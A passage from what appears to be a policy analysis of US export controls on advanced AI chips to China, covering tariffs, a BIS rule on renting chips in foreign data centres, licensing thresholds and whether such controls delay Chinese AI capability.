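| 25% import tariff on chips bound for China | Probably needs the security exception | Allowed only if it is really a tax on imports |

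The tariff probably needs the exception because the United States promised its trading partners in the 1990s not to charge tariffs on semiconductors. A tax on exports to China alone would raise a different problem, since GATT members generally have to treat one another's trade equally.

### Renting chips in another country

Until a BIS rule restricting the practice took effect on 19 November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them in a data centre abroad. Dong mentions that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained models on computers rented from the American company Oracle.

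A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same applies to companies from other restricted countries, such as Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. By comparison, the European Union wants each of its planned AI "gigafactories" to hold at least 100,000 advanced chips. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to run experiments, but not to train a leading model.

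BIS will decide licence applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, so the rule isn't an absolute ban. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Some may drop their Chinese customers instead. Nvidia has warned that serving them could lead to lawsuits, according to Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026).

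Congress could certainly forbid such rentals, but whether it has authorized BIS to do so is less clear. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. In early December, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

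### Does denying chips remove a capability?

Dong points out that Huawei, Cambricon and other companies also sell AI chips in China. Denying the country Nvidia's chips therefore reduces the computing power available to Chinese developers without making advanced AI impossible there.

At the rate of progress that Carlsmith cites, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power could, without more chips, take a little over two years to match what the rival can do today. The rival will have improved by then, but this suggests that chip controls mostly delay a capability, and that the gap will last only if the controls keep working.

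Renting chips abroad has let Chinese companies make up for some of the chips they could not buy. If the November rule works, they will still release new models, but probably less often.

A shortage of chips also takes away combinations of actions, in Carter's sense. A company with a tenth of the chips it wants can train a large new model, answer millions of customers' questions, or run hundreds of experiments, but it can't do all three at once.

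A ban may also become less effective over time. The Tax Policy Center warned that the 15% charge would encourage smuggling and push China to make its own chips, and a ban gives China even more reason to do both. Supporters of licensed sales reply that selling American chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on them. There is little evidence for this so far, because Chinese companies have bought so few chips under the new licences. Price may not be the main reason for the low sales, since Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about whether the H20 could be tracked or switched off from abroad.

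Chip controls are also a blunt way to prevent a particular unsafe use. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, but running one can take only a handful. If a Chinese or American company publishes an open-weight model that can help make a nerve agent, someone with a few ordinary graphics cards may be able to use it, whether or not H200 exports are restricted.
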